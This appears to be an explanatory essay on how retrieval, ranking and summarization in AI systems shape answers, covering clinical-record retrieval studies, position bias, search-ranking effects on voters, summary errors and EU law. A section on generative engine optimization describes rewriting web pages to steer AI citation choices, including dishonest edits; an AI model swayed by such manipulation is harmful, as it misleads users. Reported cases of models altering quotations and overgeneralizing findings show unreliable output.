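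An engineer could test whether a chatbot's answer is impersonal by asking the same question many times with the user's saved notes and many times without them. Repetition is necessary because the wording varies even when the notes stay the same. If the two sets of answers match in substance, the answer is impersonal, since any user would have received it. An explanation of what a bond is would probably pass this test. An answer about whether bonds are a good investment is less likely to pass, because a saved note about retirement could change which risks the chatbot mentions.

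The legal tests differ on hidden tailoring. White asked whether the speaker *purports* to exercise judgment for a client, and a chatbot that silently drops amoxicillin from a list doesn't purport to do that. The British definition of a personal recommendation covers one that a firm either presents as suitable for the person or bases on the person's circumstances, so hidden tailoring could count as advice if the question were about investments.

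Turning off the memory would make the answer about antibiotics impersonal, but the answer would then include amoxicillin again, with no warning about the allergy. A law that treats every personalized answer as unlicensed practice gives companies a reason to prefer the more dangerous answer.

One compromise would let unlicensed software use personal facts to warn people but not to recommend anything. It would build on Britain's rule that a firm must stop when it knows a suggestion may not suit the customer. A chatbot could then remind a patient to tell the doctor about a past reaction to penicillin. The compromise would be harder to apply when a user is choosing between two funds, because warning the user about one comes close to recommending the other.

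## Retrieval and ranking: how choosing what to show shapes the answer

Liability and licensing rules mostly concern the finished answer. But when a language model answers from documents, other software has usually chosen which passages the model reads, and the user sees little of that selection.

### From forty thousand notes to ten passages

In *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes*, Ali, Strachan and colleagues (2026) at Children's National Hospital in Washington published the settings of one such system. They used about 40,000 notes from 200 patients who had weight-loss surgery and tested the system with 1,000 questions, each based on a known passage.

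After splitting the notes, the system uses an embedding model to turn each passage, and the question, into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them here). Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. The system compares the question's vector, q, with each passage's vector, p, by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) ÷ (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(p₁² + … + pₙ²))

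The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A separate keyword search scores the passages with the BM25 formula. The system keeps the 30 highest-scoring passages from each search. A second model, the reranker, reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders them. The top ten go to the language model.

Someone had to choose a setting at every step:

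| Step | Setting in Ali and colleagues | What it could do to page 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the notes | Delete notes under 250 characters | Remove a short note about the reaction |
| Split them | About 1,600 characters per passage | Mix the reaction with unrelated matters |
| Score the passages | One embedding model and one keyword formula | Give unusual wording a low score |
| Make the first cut | Best 30 from each search | Drop the reaction before reranking |
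| Rerank | Read at most 512 tokens of question and passage | Cut off the end of a long passage |
| Make the second cut | Best ten | Drop the reaction before the model writes |

The cleaning step is easy to overlook, but it can delete important information before anyone asks a question. If the nurse had entered "Throat closed up after penicillin. Ambulance gave adrenaline." as a separate note, this system would have deleted it because it is only about 60 characters long. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a similar filter, which drops passages of 20 tokens or fewer, and checks how many answers this removes.

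In the hospital's test, the right passage missed the first cut for 222 of the 1,000 questions and the second cut for another 172. Compared with a simpler way of merging the two lists, the reranker brought the right passage into the top ten for 171 questions and pushed it out for 31.

The simpler method gave keyword rank a weight of 0.70 and vector rank 0.30, because keyword search had worked better on these patients. Each passage scored 0.30 ÷ (60 + vector rank) plus 0.70 ÷ (60 + keyword rank), and a list that didn't include the passage added nothing. A passage ranked first by meaning but missing from the keyword list scored 0.0049, while one ranked 30th by keywords and missing from the vector list scored 0.0078. The weights work badly when a nurse describes an allergy without using the word, though they may be sensible on average.

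The language model answered correctly 63.4% of the time when it received the right passage and 25.9% when it didn't. The model was small, so a better one would probably answer correctly more often with the right passage. Some of the correct answers given without that passage may have come from other notes that repeated the same fact, but the penicillin reaction is recorded on only one page.

### Fourth place by a hundredth of a point

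Suppose the pneumonia patient's record has six passages, and the doctor asks, "Which antibiotic suits this pneumonia?" The software keeps three of them. Suppose also that each vector has four numbers, which show how much a text concerns the lungs, medicines, bad reactions and anything else, although the numbers in a real vector have no simple meaning. The question's vector is (3, 4, 0, 0).

| Passage | Vector | Score | Score after rewording the question |
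|---|---|---|---|
| Azithromycin for a chest infection | (3, 3, 0, 1) | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| List of current medicines | (0, 3, 0, 2) | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| X-ray shows pneumonia; patient felt faint afterward | (3, 0, 1, 1) | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Page 41: penicillin reaction and a sprained ankle | (0, 2, 2, 1) | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Flu vaccination, no side effects | (1, 1, 1, 3) | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Knee surgery and painkillers | (0, 1, 0, 3) | 0.25 | 0.21 |

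For page 41, the top of the formula is 4 × 2 = 8. The vectors' lengths are 5 and 3, so the score is 8 ÷ (5 × 3), or 0.53. The passage comes fourth, a hundredth of a point behind third, and the model never receives it.

Keeping four passages would restore the drug reaction. So would splitting the record into shorter passages, because the reaction would no longer share a passage with the ankle. The reaction's passage would then have the vector (0, 2, 2, 0) and a score of 0.57, ahead of the X-ray report. The doctor could also add "given any past drug reactions" to the question. If that changed the question's vector to (2, 2, 1, 0), page 41 would come third.

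But rewording the question removes the list of current medicines, which could matter if the patient takes a blood thinner that interacts with antibiotics. Keeping a fourth passage avoids this, but a record with hundreds of notes will always have another passage just below the cut-off.

No passage length works best for every question. In *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (2025), the right passage came first for 16.5% of technical questions when passages were 128 tokens long and for 61.3% when they were 512, but longer passages made results worse on some other material. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) found that 128 tokens worked best for fact-heavy questions, while scientific questions did better with passages of up to 2,048. Averaged over all questions, length seemed to make hardly any difference, so an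 engineer who looked only at the average would miss how much the best length depends on the type of question.

Where a fact appears within a passage can also affect retrieval. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) traces this partly to training. Embedding models did better when a fact's position matched those in their training examples. Training on a balanced mix of positions removed most of the difference.

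### What a place in the list is worth

If the doctor reads a ranked list instead, fourth place is much less costly. Researchers call the attention an item receives because of its position its exposure. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) uses this formula, where j is the item's rank:

exposure(j) = 1 ÷ log(1 + j)

With logarithms to base 2, first place gets an exposure of 1, third gets 0.50, fourth gets 0.43 and thirtieth gets 0.20. If page 41 fell from third to fourth, it would lose about 14% of its exposure in a list, but all of it in a system that keeps only three passages.

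The logarithmic formula is an assumption about how people read. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020) assumes instead that readers may stop once they have found what they need, so an item's exposure also depends on what is above it. If half the readers stop after each page, only an eighth reach the fourth. Clicks can also fall faster down the ranking than the formula predicts. The psychologist Epstein's (2023) testimony to the US Senate included an analysis of about 300 million clicks, in which the first result drew 32.5% and the second 17.6%.

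### Order effects inside the model

A language model processes every passage in its prompt, but their order can still affect its answer. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, gave models eight web sources for each of 100 questions and varied the order. A small OpenAI model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. A small Gemini model cited it in 57% to 59% of answers, regardless of position.

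A test with only one useful document produced smaller effects. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the document that contained the answer at different positions among 19 others. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for the smallest model and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. The gap was often larger in other languages. For DeepSeek-V4, it was 2.7 points in English and 6.2 in Arabic. Position barely affected models that reasoned at length before answering.

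These results are compatible. A capable model can find the only document with the answer wherever that document is placed, but when several sources are suitable, citing the first isn't a mistake. A company could therefore report that order doesn't affect its system's accuracy even though order affects which businesses the system cites.

Engineers can't fix this by always putting important material in the same place. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that some older models did worst on facts in the middle of shorter prompts and on facts near the start of longer ones.

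### Which web pages reach an AI answer

Chen and Koudas also collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to commercial questions, mostly about American internet providers. They then sent the questions again through OpenAI's and Google's programming interfaces to see what ChatGPT and Gemini searched for.

ChatGPT's model wrote about four search queries per question, and 28% of the queries named a brand the user hadn't mentioned. The search returned 26 pages on average, and the model cited three of them. It cited 43.8% of the pages its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. Almost all of the returned pages (97%) were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries. Two runs on the same day shared only 15% of their cited pages, so a user sees one of many possible selections.

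A page's content only partly explains how highly a model ranks it. In another experiment, Chen and Koudas attached brand names to product descriptions at random and told the models that the names meant nothing. The same description reached the OpenAI model's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. The models were small, so larger ones might behave differently.

AI search engines differ in the kinds of sources they cite. In the main collection, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the internet providers' own websites, while 83% of Gemini's went to third parties. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found that a GPT model with web access favored independent reviews and publishers for products such as cars. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google's AI tools were less likely than its ordinary search to cite government and educational institutions,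 but not significantly more likely to cite websites with security threats.

The choice of what to show matters more because few people click through to the sources. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked a source it cited. When no summary appeared, 15% clicked an ordinary result.

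### Writing pages for the software to pick

Publishers have responded with generative engine optimization, which means editing pages so that AI systems will use them. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents software that automates this. The software prompts language models to explain why they choose some sources over others, turns the explanations into rules and rewrites pages to follow them. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) lists other methods, including more authoritative phrasing and extra text at the end of product descriptions.

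Adding a block of frequently asked questions, which consultants often recommend, doesn't seem to increase a page's citations. Pages with one got 18.1% more citations in Chen and Koudas's data, but the difference disappeared when they compared pages on the same website, because heavily cited websites use such blocks more often. Titles and paragraphs that closely matched people's questions were still associated with more citations.

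A clearer title may help readers as well as search software. But *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) warns that publishers could also make dishonest edits, such as inventing citations or adding unsupported claims. A search company that treats every page alike can therefore still give an advantage to publishers who have worked out what raises a page's ranking.

### Search rankings and undecided voters

The best-known evidence that ranking affects people predates AI search. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on undecided voters. For each of the first three, they recruited 102 people in San Diego to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for Australian prime minister in 2010. Participants read short biographies, picked a candidate, spent up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine and picked again. Everyone had access to the same 30 web pages,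 and only the order differed, favoring Gillard, Abbott or neither.

In the three San Diego experiments, the number of people choosing the favored candidate rose by 48.4%, 63.3% and 36.7%. In the third, the researchers moved a page favoring the other candidate into third place in the results, and no participant showed any awareness of the bias. They repeated that experiment online with 2,100 Americans and found a rise of 37.1%. Among 2,150 voters during India's 2014 election, the rise was 10.6%.

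Zweig points out in *Watching the watchers* that these percentages are easy to misread. In the first experiment, Gillard's votes rose from 8 to 22 in the group whose ranking favored her, and Abbott's rose from 23 to 24 in the group whose ranking favored him. The researchers added the two gains and divided the total, 15, by the 31 votes the favored candidates had at the start, but a real search engine could favor only one of them. Zweig calculates that the Indian rankings shifted just 2% to 4% of all participants. Epstein has also publicized an 80% figure, which applied to moderate Republicans in the American study. Zweig objects that testing enough subgroups will produce a large number by chance.

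The effect is still large in a simple comparison of the online groups after the search. Gillard got 54% of the votes with the neutral order, 70% with the order that favored her and 33% with the order that favored Abbott. But these Americans knew almost nothing about either candidate.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung accepted that the effect was consistent but doubted it would be so large in a real election. In The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), they objected that the researchers told people to search and then immediately asked for their opinions again. The rankings were also extreme, since participants generally had to reach the fourth or fifth page to find strong support for the other candidate.

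Later experiments used much the same design. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) tested 3,600 participants on a British election and found a 39.0% rise. A warning about bias reduced it to 22.1%, and labels on individual results reduced it to 13.8%. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) reported rises of 17.8% to 30.9% on topics such as fracking, among participants without strong opinions. Both papers have the same lead author as the 2015 experiments and calculate the effect the same way, so they do little to answer Zweig's or Gelman and Fung's objections.

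In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. An AI summary that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes in that direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with no summary. Putting the summary at the top instead of the middle had a smaller effect on attitudes and no significant effect on what people intended to do. The summary's content therefore mattered more than its position on the page, but in AI search, ranking also influences that content.

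It is unclear how long such effects last or whether they add up. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, from Epstein's research group, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can cause larger shifts. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a contrasting result from a field experiment, but that experiment tested covert persuasion, not ranking.

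### Can any order be neutral?

No order is neutral in its effects, because only one item can come first. The neutral list in the 2017 experiment, which alternated between pages favoring David Cameron and Ed Miliband, leaned slightly toward Cameron on the researchers' measure. To make the list, people also had to judge which candidate each page favored. Alternating works reasonably well for two candidates, but giving equal space to a medical review and a baseless rumor about a vaccine would mislead readers.

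Random order gives every item the same exposure over many searches. That may be fair to hotels competing for guests, but the doctor has one patient and needs page 41 in this search.

A ranking rule is easier to defend as neutral if "neutral" means that the rule ignores what each item says. Someone who sorts a file by date doesn't have to assess any page, and a reader who knows the rule can work out where an old note should be. But such a rule can still predictably favor some items. An alphabetical ballot always puts Abbott above Gillard, and Epstein's paper cites an experiment in which being listed first brought a candidate 15% more votes. The person who chooses alphabetical order may know which candidate it will help.

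| Order | What someone still has to choose | Where page 41 ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | Whether to use the date of the event, the note or the scan | Near the bottom, unless the scan is recent |
| Alphabetical | Which label to sort by and how to write it | Near the top under "Allergy", lower under "Nursing note" |
| Keyword match | The search word, and whether related words count | Missing for "allergy", found for "penicillin" |
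| Learned relevance | The training data, the question's wording and the cut-off | Anywhere, for reasons the score doesn't explain |

Learned relevance is the least neutral in this sense, because the software estimates how much each page matters to a question that the page's author never saw. The estimate also depends on other people's choices. Ali and colleagues' reranker, for example, was trained on searches of PubMed, a database of medical research, and an article that interests researchers may have little in common with a nursing note that matters to one patient. Even so, the right passage reached the top ten for 60.6% of questions with the reranker, compared with 43.7% for keyword search alone.

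American courts mostly treat ranked posts as other people's content, which determines who is liable for the posts but not whether someone exercised judgment in ranking them. For the pneumonia patient, the safest rule may be a deliberately biased one: the hospital could require the software to include every recorded drug reaction, whatever its score. Under that rule, someone would have decided that reactions matter more than X-ray reports, and the software would still have to recognize "throat closed up after penicillin" as a reaction.

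## Summarization: what is dropped, added and reworded

Even if the search finds page 41 and includes it in the model's prompt, the summary may leave out the penicillin reaction. The doctor asked for one page, so the model has to drop most of the sixty, which also cover a knee operation, years of blood results and a sprained ankle.

A program can summarize a document in two ways. Extractive summarization copies sentences from the source. A simple version scores each sentence by how many of the document's most frequent words it contains, then prints the ten highest-scoring sentences in their original order. Abstractive summarization produces new sentences, which can combine facts from several pages. Language models usually summarize this way.

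Copied sentences can still mislead. Suppose a note reads, "The patient's sister is allergic to penicillin. She once needed adrenaline." If the program copies only the second sentence, readers will think the patient needed the adrenaline. An abstractive summary can avoid this mistake by replacing "She" with "The patient's sister", but rewording can also introduce new errors.

### Why sixty pages don't fit on one

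Some sources show what their authors consider most important. A news article normally opens with the main event, and a research paper's abstract gives the main result. A patient's record has no such ranking, because many people wrote it over many years for different purposes. The nurse who wrote page 41 didn't know that the patient would later have pneumonia. A physiotherapist would want the summary to include the information about the ankle, but could manage without the information about penicillin. A person or program that summarizes the record therefore has to estimate what matters to the particular reader.

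Lossless compression avoids the problem. A zip program replaces repeated strings of characters with short references to earlier copies, and anyone with the program can restore the original exactly. But zipping shrinks plain English text only to about a third of its size, and nobody can read the result until they unpack it. No lossless method can shorten every text, either. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two originals would share a compressed version, and the program couldn't restore both from it.

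A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what any summary can preserve. Let X be a fact about the patient, Y the record and Z a summary produced from the record alone. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures in bits how much someone's uncertainty about X falls when they learn Y. The theorem is:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing a patient's record can't produce a text that contains more information about the patient than the record does. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are allergic to penicillin, and every record correctly shows whether the patient is. Each record provides one bit of information about the allergy. If a model mentions the allergy in only half of the allergic patients' summaries, and never in anyone else's, each summary provides 0.31 bits on average. A second model can improve the wording of those summaries, but it can't recover the missing information without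 going back to the records.

The theorem assumes that the summary depends on the patient only through the record. A model's general medical knowledge doesn't violate this assumption, since it is the same for every patient. The model can add that amoxicillin is a penicillin, which may help a reader but doesn't reveal whether this patient is allergic.

A summary can satisfy the inequality and still be false. Mutual information measures only how well a text distinguishes one case from another. A program that wrote "no allergy" for every allergic patient and "allergy" for everyone else would preserve the whole bit, even though every summary would be wrong. A model that invents allergies at random loses information, which the inequality also allows.

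### Five ways to change one sentence

Suppose a research paper says, "Of 200 adults with mild pneumonia who took the new antibiotic, 160 recovered within ten days and two had severe allergic reactions." A summary could change this sentence in five ways:

| Change | Sentence in the summary | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Of 200 adults with mild pneumonia who took the new antibiotic, 160 recovered within ten days. | Yes |
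| Emphasis | Two adults had severe allergic reactions to the new antibiotic, in a study where 160 of 200 with mild pneumonia recovered within ten days. | Yes |
| Framing | Of 200 adults with mild pneumonia who took the new antibiotic, 40 had not recovered within ten days and two had severe allergic reactions. | Yes |
| Overgeneralization | The new antibiotic is an effective treatment for pneumonia. | No, the study covered only mild cases in adults |
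| Invention | The new antibiotic worked better than amoxicillin. | No, the sentence doesn't mention amoxicillin |

Shortening a text always means leaving something out. It doesn't require overgeneralizing or inventing anything, but it encourages overgeneralizing because words that limit a claim, such as "mild" and "adults", take up space. The categories overlap because dropping "mild" both omits a detail and broadens the claim.

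### The same care record for a man and a woman

Omissions are hard to study because people disagree about what a summary should include. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, avoided this problem by comparing summaries with each other. He took 617 descriptions of older people's care needs from a London local authority and used a model to make a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. Four models then summarized both versions at several lengths, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the summarizing model.

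Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Google's Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms for men, and more often described their medical histories as "complex". In one pair, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" after a fall, while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Both descriptions are accurate, but a care manager who read only the second might think the case less urgent.

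Rickman also searched the summaries for 54 medical terms that didn't appear in the original descriptions. Out of about 1.6 million opportunities, the four models invented a term 18 times. The differences therefore came mainly from what Gemma left out. The descriptions were at most 500 words long, so the study doesn't show what happens with a sixty-page file.

A 2026 commentary, *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, reasonably attributes the gap in Gemma's summaries to its training, since Llama 3 did the same task without the gap. But it also describes Gemma as rewording women's conditions as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. In Rickman's counts, Gemma used more mental-health terms for men, and an older model, BART, used "emotional" more often for women. Academic authors can also misreport a study's findings when they summarize it.

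### Changes in tone and position

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often summaries change the framing of the original. Four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small Llama models, summarized 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. A fifth model labeled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label differed between original and summary in 21.86% of cases. Almost all these changes were to or from neutral, such as a positive review with a neutral summary.

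This figure probably includes some summaries that most readers would consider fair. In one example, a buyer likes a tablet's apps, complains about its storage and battery, and decides to return it. The labeling model labeled the review neutral and the summary negative. But the summary mentions the apps, the complaints and the return, and a negative tone seems right for a product the buyer is sending back.

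To study emphasis, the researchers checked whether each summary was closer in meaning to the first third of its source than to the middle third. By their threshold, 5.94% of the summaries favored the beginning. That is a small share, and the emphasis may have been appropriate in some of those summaries, because people often put their main point first.

Attempts to fix one problem sometimes made another worse. When one Llama model summarized each third of a review separately, its summaries matched the whole text better, but the share of summaries that favored the beginning rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. Making negative words less likely only reduced the same model's changes in tone from 14.5% to 13.6%, while the share favoring the beginning rose to 18.4%.

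### From one trial to everyone

Overgeneralization matters most when a doctor might act on the broader claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the papers they came from. They counted three changes:

- A finding about particular people became a claim about a whole category.
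- The past tense became the present.
- A description became a recommendation.

One paper reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the doses, the 26 weeks or the placebo.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had a narrow conclusion that became broad in the summary. The researchers requested each summary twice, once with a simple prompt and once with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

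| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Asking for accuracy backfired for three of these models. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this is like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. Setting the temperature (the randomness of the model's word choice) to zero worked better, cutting the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

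The researchers also compared the models' summaries with summaries of the same articles that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. The experts were writing for other experts, so a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often than they did.

The counts include some harmless changes. According to one abstract, drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. In a summary, this became "does not significantly increase." The change of tense would mislead few readers. Turning a finding about 26 weeks into a general claim of safety is much more serious, but each change counts as one overgeneralization in the study.

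### Invented and altered quotations

Invention is easy to check for in news answers because anyone can compare a quotation with the speaker's words. For BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to news questions, which the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, most often with sourcing (31%) or accuracy (20%). Gemini had problems in 76% of its answers, while the other three had them in 30% to 37%.

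These assistants search the web before they write, so the figures include errors in retrieval as well as in summarizing. The broadcasters also compete with the assistants for readers, which may have made some ratings harsher. The findings on quotations depend less on opinion. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy.

Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham contained three such errors. It changed a union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. The new wording would have been only slightly milder than the original as a paraphrase, but the quotation marks made it a false quotation. Two other quotations in the answer appeared in none of the cited articles.

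### Which faults have shrunk

The BBC had run a smaller version of the study in December 2024, so BBC/EBU could compare two rounds of BBC ratings. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Confusion of opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%, and missing context from 22% to 13%. Accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve in accuracy. The first round used paid versions of several assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the progress.

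The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research regularly. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still reported the 45% figure, which describes models that are now more than a year old.

*AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a newer test, in which the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, based questions on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The results are encouraging about how chatbots handle false claims, but they don't show whether chatbots summarize a true article faithfully.

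The 2026 evidence suggests that when models summarize medical records, omitting facts is now a much bigger problem than inventing them. The models in the Stanford test rarely misstated the record but often left out facts that clinicians wanted.

The evidence on overgeneralization is less encouraging. The newest models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested date from early 2025, and most broadened conclusions more often than older ones did. Later models may have improved, but someone would have to repeat the test to find out.

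### An 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of failure

A summary of the antibiotic study has to report that 160 patients recovered, that 40 did not, or both. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this choice changes the advice a model gives after reading the sentence.

Researchers prepared 240 decisions about matters such as medical treatments, investments and legal claims, each with four different probabilities of success. Each question had two versions, one giving the chance of a good outcome and the other giving the matching chance of not getting it. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed between the two versions in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. The rate was 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

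Direct reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. The most common change was from uncertain to no when the text gave the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. That difference still matters to someone deciding whether to have an operation.

Random variation explains only a small part of the effect. When the researchers repeated identical questions with three of the models, the answers differed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% between the two wordings.

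A simple remedy is to state both probabilities in the question, which cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves cut it only to 22.8%. Consistent advice can still be bad, though, and most of the invented scenarios had no right answer to check it against.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried broader kinds of rewording, mainly on small models, and report that 28.6% of decisions changed on average. Much of that may be ordinary instability, since simple paraphrases changed 18% to 22% of decisions, compared with 36% to 47% when they retold a scenario to highlight different values. Some retellings also do not strictly keep the facts the same. One turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate", which removes the claim that the ideology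 is harmful.

The probability experiment is cleaner because its two versions are mathematically equivalent. Its result matters for a hospital that uses one model to summarize research and another to suggest treatments. The first model could make the second more cautious about the antibiotic by writing "40 had not recovered", and nobody who checked that sentence would find a mistake.

### Keeping a system close to its sources

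The strictest design allows only quotation. The model chooses line numbers, and ordinary software copies those lines from the record. Since the model never retypes the words, it can't turn "savage" into "drastic", and a program can confirm each quotation by searching for the exact string. But the model can still choose the wrong lines, put them in a misleading order or include the mention of adrenaline without the sentence showing that it refers to the sister. The doctor also gets a page of fragments in other people's shorthand, which may take longer to read than a good summary.

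Another design lets the model write its own sentences but attaches a citation to each one. This makes checking faster if the cited page supports the sentence, but often it doesn't. In late May 2025, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was still pope, more than a month after his death, and one of its links went to the Wikipedia page about Yle. Citations also don't show what the model left out.

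Developers can also have a second model check each sentence against the source and label it as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. This model could catch the invented comparison with amoxicillin and, if it were strict about scope, the general claim about pneumonia. It would correctly label the other three altered sentences about the antibiotic as supported.

When errors are rare, most of the checker's warnings may be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported. A checker that catches 90% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones would raise about 59 warnings, only nine of them correct. A doctor who found that five in six warnings were mistaken might stop reading them.

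To find omissions, a checker also needs to know which facts belong in the summary. A hospital could list them, including allergies, current medicines and serious diagnoses. Someone then has to decide what goes on the list, and the summary can still leave out a fact that nobody thought to list.

The *OmitEHR* detector learned from clinicians' past summaries, so the hospital doesn't have to write a list, but it may also have learned the clinicians' habits. If they tended to leave out women's health problems, the detector could treat the same omissions as normal.

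## When an output counts as influencing a decision, and whether people check it

A summary can change someone's decision even if every fact in it is right, and it can leave out a fact without affecting any decision. Several newer laws therefore take into account how much an output matters to a decision, as well as what the software does with a document. These laws cover decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, so hiring is a more useful example here than pneumonia.

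Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for a job and uses a language model to reduce each CV to five lines. One applicant stopped working for three years to care for a dying parent, and explains this on her second page. Her summary includes the line "No employment from 2021 to 2024." A recruiter reads the summary and rejects her. The line is accurate, and the model didn't recommend anything.

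### A credit score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

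Under this wording, a company that produces a score can argue that another company makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued this after a lender refused a woman a loan. According to the CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told the woman her score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only sent information to its business partners, which made the actual decisions.

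The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit. If the score counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would not have to explain how the score worked, and the bank usually couldn't because it didn't know.

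SCHUFA's duties therefore depend partly on how other companies behave. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The same score might fall outside Article 22 if lenders treated it as one consideration among several. The judges did not need to say how much less often than in "almost all cases" banks could follow the score before it stopped counting as a decision.

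A vendor that supplies a "fit" score is in much the same position as SCHUFA if employers reject nearly everyone who scores badly. Article 22 is harder to apply to the five-line summary. The applicant would have to show that recruiters reject almost everyone whose summary mentions a gap, and then argue that writing the line about the gap was the decision. That argument seems weak, because the recruiter chose to treat a gap as disqualifying.

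### The EU AI Act asks before the product is sold

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems with uses it lists as high-risk, including recruitment. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, amendments adopted this year postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

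Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it does not materially influence decisions. To qualify, the system must be intended for at least one of these:

- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment

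A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their reliability or performance at work.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that a system in one of the four categories needs no separate assessment of its risk. The provider classifies the system itself, before selling it, based on what it intends the system to do. So although the exemption is about influence, nobody has to measure what recruiters do with the output. A provider also can't obtain the exemption simply by requiring a person to approve each result.

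Under the draft, software that organizes the information in CVs into a searchable database is exempt. Software that searches for people who match a recruiter's own criteria and produces a shortlist is high-risk. So is software that scores applicants, even if recruiters can overrule it.

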